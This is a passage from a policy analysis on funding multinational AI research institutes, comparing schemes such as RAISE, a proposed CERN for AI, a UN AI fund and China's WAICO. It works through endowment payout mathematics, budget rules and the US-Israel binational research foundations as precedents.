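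Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a "CERN of AI". In an article for Science|Business, a research policy news site, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words" because it has since applied the label to a series of supercomputers and a bundle of grant calls. Hoos and Irgens are chair and deputy chair of the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories.

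They list six attributes that they think made CERN successful:

- A treaty gives it political legitimacy and financial stability.
- It takes only public money, and no company, single country or body such as the Commission controls it.
- Each member sends both a scientist and a political delegate to the governing body.
- Its funding is large and can support projects for decades.
- It concentrates people and equipment in one place.
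- Visiting scientists take what they learn back to their home institutions.

RAISE lacks most of these. It has no treaty and no central site, the Commission designed it, and the pilot's calls end with Horizon Europe in 2027. Unlike Current AI and the Alignment Project, it does run on public money. But the €107 million is only about 0.1% of Horizon Europe's €93.5 billion, and roughly 0.3% of what the Centre for Future Generations estimated a CERN for AI would cost in its first three years.

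The Centre for Future Generations has also criticised RAISE, mainly for lacking focus. It warns that the scheme could become "everything and nothing at once", and would prefer an independent institution with a central hub for basic AI research and a network of programmes across Europe.

The Commission bases its case for RAISE on who would use it. According to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*, Maria Cristina Russo, a director in the Commission's research department, told a conference that the platform would give a biologist in Copenhagen or a climate scientist in Warsaw access to large-scale AI. A network that links existing facilities may well be more useful to these researchers than a new laboratory in another country. Russo also argued that the United States and China are strong in AI but have no dedicated strategy for using it in science, which leaves Europe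 an opening.

The €107 million also excludes some support that RAISE's users might get. According to CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*, another €600 million from Horizon Europe will support access to AI "gigafactories", the very large computing centres that the EU is planning. Jones (2025), in *Europe funds AI science institute to close gap with US and China*, describes European public programmes as a substitute for private companies' investment in the US and China.

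I find Russo's argument a good one for a grant programme.

 

It doesn't resolve the complaint about the name, though. RAISE is also weak evidence that European governments would pay for a shared laboratory, because the Commission funded it from a research budget those governments had already agreed. Hoos and Irgens want a coalition of EU members and like-minded countries to found a real CERN for AI. They don't say what it would cost, and each government would have to make a new decision to pay.

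### A UN fund and a Chinese organisation, so far without budgets

The United Nations has been trying to raise money to help poorer countries develop their own AI skills and computing. In July 2025 its Secretary-General, António Guterres, sent member states a report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). As the title suggests, it covered only voluntary contributions from governments and others. Guterres said in a speech to the United Nations that the options included philanthropic money, cheap loans, computing credits, fellowships and shared regional centres. He promised consultations on a Global Fund for AI Capacity Development.

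At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for a Global AI Fund, which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). In July he was still promising to present recommendations for the fund soon, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. By then, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a related UN network. Nominating a centre costs a government much less than paying into a fund, and no pledge to the fund appears to be public.

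China has founded an intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Its planned work includes training, joint research and help for developing countries that want to use AI. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 and eight more joined shortly afterwards. Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. On 9 November China's foreign ministry said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet.

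The agreement commits WAICO to a vision of "joint contribution" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), but no budget or scale of payments appears to be public. The most concrete offer so far is a contribution in kind from the host. Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

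WAICO got 37 signatures within weeks, while GPAI's members couldn't agree on a hosting deal in a year of talks. I suspect this is because WAICO's members have not yet had to discuss who will pay. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, asks whether WAICO's members will end up adopting Chinese-led standards. If China values that influence, it has a reason to cover most of WAICO's costs itself, much as the United States planned to do for MAIRI's launch.

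The declarations of November 2026 don't seem to include research funding either. Six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which deals with outside testing and incident alerts. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact covers human oversight and risk disclosure, and Guterres called that month for a global framework to manage those risks. The partnership of bridge powers is also still a proposal, with no public sign of government funding.

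### The sums side by side

| Scheme | Governments paying | Amount | Form of payment | Largest payer's share | From companies and foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI's Montreal centre | Canada, Quebec | Up to C$15 million over five years, promised in 2019 | Grants from the host's own governments | Canada's federal government, 67% | None of the C$15 million; part of a separate $2.7 million from Google.org |
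| GPAI's secretariat | Member governments | €54,000 each before the merger; then €20,000 a year from those outside the OECD budget | Membership fees | Equal fees before the merger | None known |
| Current AI | France, Germany, Finland, Chile, Nigeria | Over $400 million promised; $3.2 million in first grants | Voluntary | France, a little over 25% | Not public; less than 75% |
| Alignment Project | UK, Canada, Australia | £27 million, awarded to about 60 projects | Voluntary | OpenAI, 21% (largest public figure) | At least 21% |
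| RAISE | EU members, through the EU budget | €107 million, in grant calls for 2026–27 | Obligatory payments to the EU budget | EU budget, 100% | None |
| UN fund | None known | Target of $3 billion | Voluntary | None | None known |
| WAICO | None known except China | No public budget; 5,000 training places | In kind | China | None known |

The GPAI fees and Canada's C$1 million are the only amounts in the table, apart from the EU budget, that clearly went from one national government to a fund or office abroad. Germany, Finland, Chile, Nigeria and Australia may have paid more, but without published figures their payments can do little to persuade others to contribute.

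GovConExec's *OpenAI, Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project to Strengthen Safe AI Development* values the British fund at $36.3 million. With the Montreal centre, Current AI and RAISE, the total is about $570 million, which includes the private money and is spread over several years. Fortune reported in October that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 alone, or roughly $600 million a day.

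The comparison is a little unfair, because most of Amazon's money goes into data centres and equipment for selling services, while the joint funds mostly pay for research and tools. An institute like MAIRI would need far less money than Amazon. An institute that trained its own frontier models would need far more than MAIRI, and governments have not jointly provided that much money so far.

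## How does an endowment turn one payment into yearly research money?

None of the joint AI schemes so far appears to rely on investment income. In an endowed institute, a board would invest the governments' capital in shares, bonds and other assets. A payout rule would set how much the institute could spend each year, and the board would reinvest any earnings above that amount.

### Why the institute can't spend all the interest

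Suppose governments give an institute $304 million, and the fund earns 7% a year while prices rise by 3%. It earns $21.3 million in the first year. If the institute spends all its earnings every year, the fund stays at $304 million, but 3% inflation halves what that money can buy in about 23 years. The endowments of the research foundations that the United States set up with Israel have also lost value after inflation.

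The board could instead reinvest $9.1 million, which is 3% of the fund, and let the institute spend the other 4%, or $12.15 million. The fund and the budget would then both keep pace with prices. The institute would have less to spend than under the first arrangement for about 19 years, and more after that. A director on a five-year contract therefore has a reason to prefer the first arrangement, so the founders need to write down the payout rule before anyone starts spending.

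The economist James Tobin wrote in 1974 that the trustees of an endowed institution are "guardians of the future against the claims of the present". *Portfolio Choice with Sustainable Spending* (Campbell and Sigalov, 2020) quotes Tobin and studies investors who may spend only what they expect to earn. It gives Norway's oil fund as another example. The government may spend, on average, only the fund's expected real return, which the fund's manager puts at about 3%. The assumed return was 4% until 2017.

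### How large a lasting fund has to be

The capital for a fund that is meant to last for ever is

E = C / (r − g)

where E is the endowment, C is spending in the first year, r is the real return and g is the yearly growth of research costs in real terms. If costs grow by g, the fund has to grow by g as well, so the institute can spend only the part of the return that is left over. The formula also gives the present value of all the future budgets added together: C/(1 + r) for the first year, C(1 + g)/(1 + r)² for the second, and so on without end. That sum is finite only if r is larger than g.

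For MAIRI, C is the $12.15 million a year in the commission's *Funding Recommendation Table*. With a real return of 4% and no real growth in costs, the endowment must be about $304 million, or 25 years' budget paid at once. With a return of 5% and costs that grow by 2%, it must be $405 million. The table shows how much the required endowment changes with these assumptions.

| Real return | Costs flat | Costs grow 1% a year | Costs grow 2% a year | Costs grow 3% a year |
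|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $405 million | $608 million | $1,215 million | No finite sum |
| 4% | $304 million | $405 million | $608 million | $1,215 million |
| 5% | $243 million | $304 million | $405 million | $608 million |

These sums assume that the institute receives its first payout at the end of the first year. To spend from the first day, it would need one more year's budget, which raises the $304 million figure to $316 million. The sums also cover only what the commission wanted from the United States, so an institute whose budget also included foreign contributions would need a larger endowment.

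The "costs flat" column is probably too optimistic. Most of the $12.15 million was for research and personnel, and over long periods pay tends to rise faster than prices. Pay for AI researchers is an extreme case because companies compete for the same people. According to *The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic earns about $14 million in revenue per employee, more than MAIRI's whole yearly budget. An endowed institute could pay academic salaries but would be unwise to promise to match such a company's pay.

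### What return a board can count on

*Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) puts the real return since 1900 at 6.6% a year on American shares and 1.6% on American bonds. A fund with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds would have earned roughly 4.6% a year. The United States was one of the luckier markets, though, and the same mix across developed countries as a group would have earned a little under 4%. History therefore supports a return of about 4% before management fees. Fees of half a percentage point would raise the endowment MAIRI needs from $304 million to $347 million. Marsh expects slower compounding in future, according to the trade publication Investment Officer.

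American universities mostly spend more than 4% of their endowments each year. The *2025 NACUBO-Commonfund Study of Endowments* surveyed 657 colleges and related foundations and found an average payout of 4.9% in the 2025 fiscal year. Their funds had returned 6.6% a year over 25 years, or only about 4% after inflation. They can afford the difference partly because donors keep giving, including almost $14 billion in new gifts that year. Governments that have agreed to pay once are unlikely to keep adding to a fund, so a shared institute should probably set a lower rate.

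The return in the formula must be the compound return, not the simple average of the yearly returns. A fund that gains 30% one year and loses 20% the next has an average return of 5%, but it grows by only 4% over the two years, or about 2% a year. A board that paid out 5% a year on that record would be spending some of its capital. Campbell and Sigalov note that if a fund keeps spending its simple average return, its wealth and spending become ever more likely to approach zero.

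The main result of their model is that an investor who may spend only the expected return takes more risk when safe interest rates fall, because that is the only way to keep up current spending. They also show that a group of university endowments and state funds generally moved into riskier assets as safe rates fell between 1997 and 2020. Governments that fix a payout rate for an institute may therefore want to set limits on investment risk at the same time.

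### A market fall in the first year

A fund that earns 4% on average will still lose a great deal in some years. According to Dimson and colleagues, shares and bonds have each lost more than 70% in real terms several times since 1900, although a 60:40 mix has never fallen by more than half. Paying out a fixed sum every year is therefore dangerous. In a model by the investment firm Elm Wealth (2021), a fund that paid out the same amount each year, whatever its returns, had a roughly even chance of running out of money within about 35 years.

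If markets fell by 30% in the first year, MAIRI's $304 million fund would hold about $200 million after paying that year's budget. If it then earned a steady 4% a year in real terms, how it fared would depend on the payout rule.

| Payout rule | Budget in year 2 | Budget in year 5 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same real sum every year | $12.15 million | $12.15 million | The fund runs out in year 29 |
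| 4% of the latest value | $8.0 million | $8.0 million | Stays at $8.0 million |
| Yale's smoothing formula, with a 4% rate | $12.15 million | $10.0 million | Settles near $7.0 million |
| Same real sum, but never above 7% of the fund | $12.15 million | $12.15 million | Falls by about 3% a year from year 8 |

Spending a fixed share of the endowment's latest value each year protects the fund. But if a bad year on the stock market cut that value by a third, the institute's budget would also fall by a third, and it would have to dismiss researchers or end fellowships early.

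Smoothing rules spread the cut over several years. Yale's rule set each year's spending at 80% of the previous year's spending plus 20% of a fixed rate applied to the endowment's value two years earlier, as the student newspaper Yale Daily News reported from the university's 2015 endowment update. The fixed rate is 5.25%, according to the newspaper's *Yale's endowment, explained*, and the formula makes the university spend a larger percentage of the fund when its value drops. Smoothing gives the institute time to plan but leaves it with a smaller fund, which is why the smoothed budget in the example ends up $1 million lower than the unsmoothed one.

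The last row is a version of the "snake-in-the-tunnel" approach described in *Evaluating Spending Policies in a Low-Return Environment*. Spending moves smoothly unless it leaves a band, here 3% to 7% of the fund. Wang, Chapman and colleagues (2018) found that this approach may make spending cuts much less likely in the short run than a moving average of past values does. In the example, the first cut comes late, but by then the institute has been spending more than the fund earns for six years. Unless returns improve, both the fund and the budget keep shrinking.

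Some American institutions use similar limits. Cambridge Associates' *Spending Policies and Practices FY 2025* (2026) gives examples that keep the payout between 3% and 5%, or between 4% and 6%, of the fund's current value. It also reports that 91% of institutions left their target rate unchanged from the year before, so most boards seem to let the formula set the payout.

If the institute spends a fixed sum each year, an early fall in the fund's value does more harm than a late one, because the fund has had no good years to build up a cushion. If it always spends the same share of the fund, the order of good and bad years doesn't affect the fund's final value. The founders could reduce the risk of an early fall by paying in the capital over several years or by keeping the first few budgets small. But paying in stages would again make the institute depend on governments to keep a promise.

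Exchange rates can also cause bad years. An institute that pays salaries in euros from a fund in dollars can lose money when the dollar falls against the euro, even if markets don't fall. Dimson and colleagues find that currency movements have added about 6 percentage points to the yearly volatility of foreign shares and bonds.

### Spending the capital as well

Founders who don't need the institute to last for ever can use a sinking fund. The yearly payment is

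C = E × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

where n is the number of years until the capital is gone. At 4% real, $300 million pays about $27 million a year for 15 years, against $12 million a year for ever. In the first year the fund earns $12 million and pays out $27 million, which leaves $285 million. The earnings get smaller each year and the capital makes up the rest, until the last payment empties the account. To give MAIRI its $12.15 million for 15 years, governments would need to put in $135 million, less than half the price of a permanent endowment.

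A sinking fund also depends much less on investment returns than a permanent endowment does. If the board put the $300 million into safe bonds and earned 1.6% a year in real terms, the American average since 1900, a permanent endowment could pay $4.8 million a year, while the 15-year sinking fund could pay almost $23 million. The board could therefore avoid shares and give up only about a sixth of the sinking fund's yearly budget.

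The obvious drawback is that the institute closes after 15 years unless someone pays again. That may matter less in AI than in other fields, because nobody can say with much confidence what an AI institute should be doing in 2041. But hiring gets harder towards the end, when a researcher would be joining for only the last three or four years.

### The same sums for a CERN for AI

The CERN for AI that CFG proposed would cost €30–35 billion over three years, or about €10–12 billion a year. To cover that permanently from an endowment that pays out 4% a year, governments would have to put in roughly €250–290 billion. That is about eight times the cost of the three-year programme and nearly three times the EU's whole Horizon Europe research budget. At late-2025 exchange rates, it is about a third of the combined endowments of the 657 institutions in the NACUBO survey.

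This somewhat overstates the capital needed, because about €25 billion of CFG's total is for data centres, which would not need replacing every three years. If members paid for those separately and endowed only the rest, the capital would fall to between €42 billion and €83 billion. That is still far more than governments have jointly put into AI research, and it excludes the cost of the replacement chips the institution would soon need.

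No endowment is big enough to keep paying for training the largest models. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the cost of leading training runs would rise about 2.4-fold a year. In the formula, g is then 140% and r is 4%, so costs grow much faster than the fund, whatever its starting size.

A fund could in principle cover a limited period. If a leading run costs $0.5 billion in the first year and the cost keeps growing at this rate, paying for one run a year would take about $24 billion for five years and about $1.6 trillion for ten. The tenth run alone would cost $1.3 trillion, so the growth has to slow at some point. The founders would have to guess when, and if the growth lasted one year longer than they guessed, the bill would more than double.

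More recent figures are worse for the endowment. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that spending is growing fourfold a year. To match that quarter's pace, an endowment would have to yield $40 billion a year, an amount Anthropic's spending would exceed within months. At 4%, that yield would require an endowment of $1 trillion, slightly more than the 657 American institutions have altogether.

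### A fixed amount of compute

Computing costs should fall for an institute that doesn't try to keep up. Epoch AI calculated from chip sales and prices that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year between 2023 and 2025, after inflation. The price of a fixed amount of computing power therefore fell by about a third each year. The estimate uses performance figures from manufacturers' specification sheets, which can differ considerably from what researchers get in practice. The price of running models has fallen even faster. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of performance on standard tests dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

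For such an institute, g is negative, which reduces the endowment it needs. If chip prices kept falling by a third a year, less than three years' spending would be enough to endow a fixed amount of compute for ever. But that amount would soon be too small to matter, because the compute leading developers use for training grows about fivefold each year. An institute that spent the same sum on compute every year would get 49% more each year, but its compute would still shrink by about 70% a year relative to a leading run.

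Renting AI chips has become more expensive lately. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the price of one-year contracts for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rose by about 40% between October 2025 and March 2026 as demand jumped. By mid-October the H100 cost $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, MAIRI's whole $12.15 million would rent about 500 H100s for a year, while the largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

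Older chips give some relief from rising rents. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı found that the typical advertised rent for chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, while rent for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. Some of that increase may come from changes in which chips and providers Sarı could compare. Even so, a board that assumed steadily falling prices would have budgeted too little for 2026. An institute that rents chips would need a reserve for such years or long fixed-price contracts.

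### Which costs suit an endowment

An endowment works for costs that are fairly steady and grow more slowly than investments do. A secretariat is the easiest case. At 4%, a government could have replaced its old yearly fee of €54,000 to the Global Partnership on AI with a single payment of €1.35 million. A fellowship of $100,000 a year takes $2.5 million if its value only has to keep up with prices, or $5 million if it has to grow 2% a year faster than prices. An endowment can pay for permanent research staff on the same terms, if the institute accepts that some will leave for companies. It can also cover a modest computing budget for work on existing models or small experiments.

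An endowment is a poor way to pay for a large data centre, even when costs stop growing, because most of the money is due before the institute opens. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI. An endowment of $22.5 billion would cover the running costs but not new servers, which account for 60% of the total cost of owning the centre. Members that wanted an institute to build frontier models would have to vote new money for hardware every few years, however much they had already put into its endowment.

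## Why might a foreign government prefer an endowment, and why might it refuse?

An endowment can cover an institute's steady costs only if governments agree to pay into it. The argument that foreign governments would agree comes mainly from a short passage in the Stanford blueprint for MAIRI.

Zhang and colleagues judged that endowments put the fewest barriers in the way of foreign involvement. They also argued that an endowed foundation becomes self-sufficient without more government money, and that contributions to an endowment take less administration, which lowers a government's overheads. They said only that self-sufficiency and low overheads "may be appealing" to foreign governments, and they cited no government that had said so.

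Their evidence on administration is that the U.S.-Israel Binational Science Foundation spends 95% of its yearly budget on research grants. A grant-maker with a small staff can evidently be cheap to run, but this is weak evidence of how much work a foreign ministry would save, and an institute with its own laboratory would have much higher running costs. They considered mostly American barriers, such as the contract rules at federal research centres, and didn't examine those a partner government faces at home.

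Israel and India have each endowed research funds jointly with the United States, so foreign support for an endowment is plausible. But an institute with many members would be asking for something different from these two-country funds, and each likely attraction of an endowment needs testing.

### What an endowment could offer a partner

With an endowment, a parliament has to approve the money only once. British ministers need Parliament's authority before each year's spending (HM Treasury, 2026), but a minister who joins an endowed institute needs it in only one year, and later ministers have no payment to cancel.

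Avoiding an annual vote matters less for a small subscription, because parliaments mostly vote on departments' totals and rarely debate a line of $1.5 million. The greater risk is that ministry officials looking for savings may find a foreign subscription easy to cut. But a single payment worth twenty years of subscriptions would attract more opposition than any one year's payment. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, wanted foundations to pay for a new AI governance body because getting commitments from governments takes so long. An endowment would take at least as long to negotiate as a subscription, and probably longer, since governments couldn't correct the terms a year later.

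An endowment also limits what a government can lose. CERN's members had to deal with a collider whose cost rose by more than half, whereas an endowed institute that overspends has no claim on its founders. But this works only if the founders will let the institute shrink. The Binational Science Foundation has struggled with rising research costs because nobody has added to its endowment since 1984. Zhang and colleagues inferred from this that endowed foundations may need continuous extra support from American agencies. In its *Scottish Public Finance Manual*, the Scottish Government tells officials to consider the risk that a body will ask for more money because its fund hasn't grown as expected.

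Equal votes are another possible attraction. Ten governments could follow the two-country foundations and split MAIRI's $304 million endowment equally, with each paying about $30 million and having one vote. But New Zealand, a possible partner, has an economy roughly a hundredth the size of the American one. Equal shares would limit the fund to ten times the poorest member's payment, so a sliding scale is more practical.

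Governments can agree on equal votes without an endowment. Each CERN member has one vote, although contributions depend on national income. But when members pay every year, the largest payer can often get its way by hinting that it may pay less, whatever the voting rules. An endowment removes this leverage, because a government that has already handed over its capital has only its vote. This may be the best reason for a small partner of the United States to want an endowment, and it is a reason for the United States to refuse one.

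A partner also has reason to want some distance from the host's yearly politics, which had worried Japan about the Texas collider. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten 2026), a paper from the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, gives a more recent example. The US government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which had a budget of $10 million, and changed its mission less than two years after founding it.

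An endowment would have helped only a little in that case, because a government can rewrite its own agency's mandate without touching the agency's money. A university can do much the same to a centre it hosts. In April 2024, Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute, an influential centre for research on AI and other long-term risks. The philosophy faculty had frozen the centre's fundraising in 2020 and declined to renew staff contracts in 2023. Wallsten says that the funding had not disappeared, and attributes the closure to a poor fit with how the university governs departments. Some accounts also mention controversies about the centre's director.

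MAIRI was also to be based inside a university. A partner that paid $30 million would therefore want a separate legal body, with its own board, to own both the endowment and the institute. Otherwise the university could take control of the institute's work without touching the endowment.

A government may also get its capital back. The institute spends a subscription, but an endowment would still exist if the institute closed, and the founding agreement could return each member's share. If a government borrowed $30 million at 4% and got the $30 million back after twenty years, it would have lost only the interest, $1.2 million a year.

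The founders would then have to decide who can close the institute. If one government can withdraw its share at any time, the money is hardly safer than a subscription, and a finance minister who is short of cash will be tempted to take it back. If every member has to agree, no government can count on getting its money back. An institute in trouble may also have spent part of its capital before anyone votes to close it.

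Protection from the largest payer's threats seems the most reliable of these advantages. The others depend heavily on the founding agreement, and governments could get some of them, such as equal votes, without an endowment.

### $30 million now or $1.5 million a year

Suppose a partner government can either pay $30 million into the endowment today or pay a subscription of $1.5 million a year forever, starting in a year. It borrows the money in both cases. At an interest rate of 4%, borrowing the $30 million costs $1.2 million a year, so the endowment is cheaper. At 6%, it costs $1.8 million a year, so the subscription is cheaper. The two options cost the same at 5%.

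No treasury can be sure that it will want to pay forever. The table shows how many years of subscription payments would cost as much as the endowment in present value, which is the sum a government would need to set aside today to cover those payments. I calculated the present value using the government's borrowing rate.

| Borrowing rate | Yearly interest on $30 million | Years until a fixed $1.5 million costs as much | Years if the $1.5 million rises by 3% a year |
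|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $0.9 million | 31 | 21 |
| 4% | $1.2 million | 41 | 23 |
| 5% | $1.5 million | Never | 27 |
| 6% | $1.8 million | Never | 32 |

At any of these rates, a government that expects to leave within twenty years should prefer the subscription, unless it can get its capital back. At 4%, ten years of fixed payments have a present value of only $12.2 million.

The freedom to leave has a value even if the government has no plans to use it. Suppose it borrows at 4% and sees a 5% chance, after each payment, that it will want to stop. A binding promise of $1.5 million a year for ever would cost it $37.5 million in present value. If it can stop, the expected cost is

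$1.5 million / (0.04 + 0.05) = $16.7 million

So the right to stop saves the treasury about $21 million. The institute loses the same amount in expected income, valued at the same rate, and has only a 60% chance of receiving an eleventh payment. Any promise that makes the institute's income safer reduces the treasury's saving.

The two offers would also give the institute different budgets. At a 4% payout, a $30 million endowment yields $1.2 million in the first year, a fifth less than the subscription. If the payout keeps up with 3% inflation and the subscription stays fixed, the payout becomes the larger of the two in the ninth year. The small early payout is awkward for the minister who has to defend the endowment. After the first year, the government has spent $30 million, the institute has done $1.2 million of research, and most of the benefits will arrive under other ministers. The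 same money could have paid for $6 million of research a year at home for five years.

An endowment could earn more than the government pays in interest, but it would do so by taking market risk. With a 4% real return and 3% inflation, the fund would earn about 7%, against a borrowing rate of perhaps 4%. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the manual for British departments, argues that it is generally more efficient to meet future costs from taxes as they fall due. A fund invested in private assets adds financial risk and raises net public debt. The passage concerns funds that the government holds for its own liabilities, not research institutes, but a treasury official would probably use the same argument against endowing an institute.

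### What the budget rules allow

British departments need HM Treasury's approval for every endowment, however small. The Treasury's *Delegated Authority Guidance*, updated in August 2026, classes an endowment as a payment in advance of need, meaning that the government pays before it has to and before it has received anything in return. Departments may approve some other advance payments themselves, such as software subscriptions and grants to small charities.

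HM Treasury gives several reasons against endowments. They are unusual in central government, they may encourage other bodies to ask for the same, and they create long-term funding outside the normal budget cycle. An institute wants an endowment particularly because it provides that long-term funding.

*Managing Public Money* also sets conditions that would be hard for a shared institute to meet. HM Treasury describes an endowment as a "modest one-off grant" that the recipient draws down over several years, which is closer to a sinking fund than to a permanent endowment. The recipient must need capital it couldn't raise in other ways, and must be competent to manage the fund. The Treasury compares the payment with other uses of the money and asks whether the recipient will stop depending on public funds. The recipient is normally a civil society body or similar, so an intergovernmental institute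 would be an unusual case.

The terms must also make clear that the recipient should not later ask the same donor for yearly funding. This is a problem for MAIRI as planned, because its members would also pay into an operating fund. A British department would struggle to justify an endowment if it also had to keep paying a subscription.

Paying the capital in stages might not solve the problem. HM Treasury forbids departments to make a string of endowment payments to one recipient instead of getting specific legislation for grants. A schedule of instalments agreed at the start might be acceptable, but the department would have to ask the Treasury. It also couldn't use an endowment to use up money left over at the end of the year, when a minister might otherwise find $30 million easiest to spare.

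In the United States, the host itself might need a new law. In the 1980s the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that gives grants, wanted to help state humanities councils build endowments. Its lawyers accepted that the councils couldn't invest federal grants. They proposed that the councils spend the federal money on projects and invest the matching money they raised from other donors.

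In *National Endowment for the Humanities* (1987), the Comptroller General of the United States ruled that humanities councils could not invest either federal grants or matching money in private endowments. The law allowed grants for humanities programmes but did not authorise private endowments, and matching money had to support the same programmes as the federal grant. A working note from the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service also interprets such rulings as barring endowments, but leaves room for exceptions where a grant programme's own law implies permission.

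The National Science Foundation works under different legislation, but it still might not be able to pay into MAIRI's endowment from its ordinary research grants. The ruling could also affect foreign partners. If Congress required them to match the American contribution under a grant programme, their matching money might have to pay for current research too.

Congress can solve this by authorising an endowment, as it did for Howard University. Under the U.S. Code, Howard had to match the federal grant with money from other sources, and could not spend any of the capital during a grant period of up to twenty years. After that it could use both capital and income for any educational purpose. Congress also gave USAID, then the American foreign-aid agency, broader power to fund endowments. In its *Guidelines* (1994), USAID welcomed endowments as a way to support an organisation directly, but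 told its staff to look carefully at their "unique difficulties", which inexperience often made worse.

Other governments face similar obstacles. Germany's Federal Budget Code lets ministries pay out money only when, and to the extent that, economical administration requires it, so a German ministry would have to explain why the institute needed all its capital at once. The EU's Financial Regulation provides for grants towards projects or towards a body's running costs, and permanent capital doesn't fit easily into either category.

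A government might hope to take the money from its aid budget instead. The OECD counts spending as official aid only if its main objective is the economic development and welfare of developing countries. A research institute that mainly served rich members would probably not qualify, though a separate fellowship fund for researchers from poorer countries might.

None of these rules is a complete ban, but they mean that an endowment needs more approvals than a subscription of $1.5 million a year, and sometimes a new law. The low overheads that Zhang and colleagues expected would come only after a government had done this extra work.

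### Who can stop the money?

Zhang and colleagues themselves raised the most serious objection to an endowment, which is that once a government has paid in, it can influence how the institute is run only through conditions on future contributions. They were writing about the American government, but the same would be true of a partner. A British department would have even less influence, because the institute isn't supposed to ask it for yearly money, so there may be no future contribution to attach conditions to.

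Wallsten wants an endowment for this reason. The proposed institution would be independent, with about fourteen resident scholars studying whether and how governments should govern the development of AI. It would cost roughly $12 million a year, almost the same as the American budget for MAIRI, and be funded by an irrevocable endowment of $250 million. Trustees' appointments would be staggered so that nobody could replace the whole board at once. Donors would get no board seats, no veto and no right to take their money back, so a donor that disliked the findings could do nothing about them.

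A $250 million endowment looks a little small, because spending $12 million a year from it means a payout of 4.8%. At a safer 4%, the institution would need $300 million.

Wallsten expects the money to come from AI companies, probably with one or two foundations, which makes the plan a weaker guide for governments. AI companies have a commercial interest in the findings of an institution that studies them, so keeping them off its board is an obvious safeguard. Governments have interests too, but they must account for the taxpayers' money they spend, and keeping them off the board may leave nobody whom voters can hold responsible for it.

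MAIRI's plan, in which governments set priorities and academics choose projects, is a more moderate solution. It would protect individual studies from political interference while still giving funders some say, with or without an endowment.

A treasury official would also notice a tension in Wallsten's plan. Wallsten thinks that if the institution's research has not demonstrably informed a single policy decision or company's governance choice after five years, the founders' design is wrong and should be revised or abandoned. But the donors couldn't recover their money, and the trustees would have to decide whether to act on a bad result. Wallsten warns that any organisation will find reasons to think its own work matters, and so wants outside reviewers, who could embarrass the board but couldn't cut off its income.

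A government has the most influence before it pays. Wallsten draws on work by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast on how politicians control public agencies by setting their procedures. Wallsten concludes from it that founders' choices about the board, appointments and mandate will shape an institution more than any later declaration of independence.

From this point of view, MAIRI's plan to invite partners only after the launch is a bad one. A partner that joined then would already have missed much of the early influence, and by paying into an endowment it would give up its later influence too. It would have good reason to refuse unless it could help write the founding agreement, including the rules for appointing the board.

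Founders could also give up control gradually. Wallsten would start with a small commitment and raise the endowment during the first two years of work, so donors could see some research before paying in most of the capital. For grants that pay for assets, HM Treasury suggests that a funder's right to reclaim money could decline to zero over an agreed period. A partner could likewise let a tenth of its claim on an endowment lapse each year.

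This would shift some of the risk from the partner to the institute. A researcher who joined at the start of the third year would know that the partner could still reclaim four-fifths of its contribution. The institute would have to hire more cautiously or keep enough money in reserve to honour its contracts if the partner left.

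## What do research foundations endowed by two governments show?

The United States and Israel have shared endowments for more than fifty years, long enough to show what happens after the founders have paid. Zhang and colleagues based much of their account of endowed foundations on three US–Israel bodies. The Binational Science Foundation (BSF) funds basic research, the BIRD Foundation funds product development by companies, and BARD funds agricultural research. All three still make grants, but neither government seems to have added to their capital since 1984.

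### Equal capital and equal votes

Each country promised BSF $30 million in 1972, the news agency JTA reported at the time. The two governments set up BIRD on the same terms in 1977, and each gave BARD $40 million soon afterwards. In 1984 they added a total of $120 million. The later figures come from *A Certain Future for the U.S.-Israel Technology Partnership*, an Economic Strategy Institute study from about 2012.

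| Foundation | First endowment | Endowment since 1984 | Recent activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSF | $60 million | $100 million | $20.2 million in research grants in 2025 |
| BIRD | $60 million | $110 million | $6.3 million in grant payments in 2025 |
| BARD | $80 million | $110 million | $13.2 million approved for 2026, including fellowships |

Interest on each foundation's endowment pays for grants, which an American and an Israeli apply for together. BSF's board has five members from each country, and the chair alternates between the countries every year. BIRD's board has three officials from each country, including one from each finance ministry. Once a government has paid into the endowment, it can no longer withhold that money, but it keeps half the votes. The two governments can also change the rules together, as they did in 2020 when they lifted limits on where grants could go.

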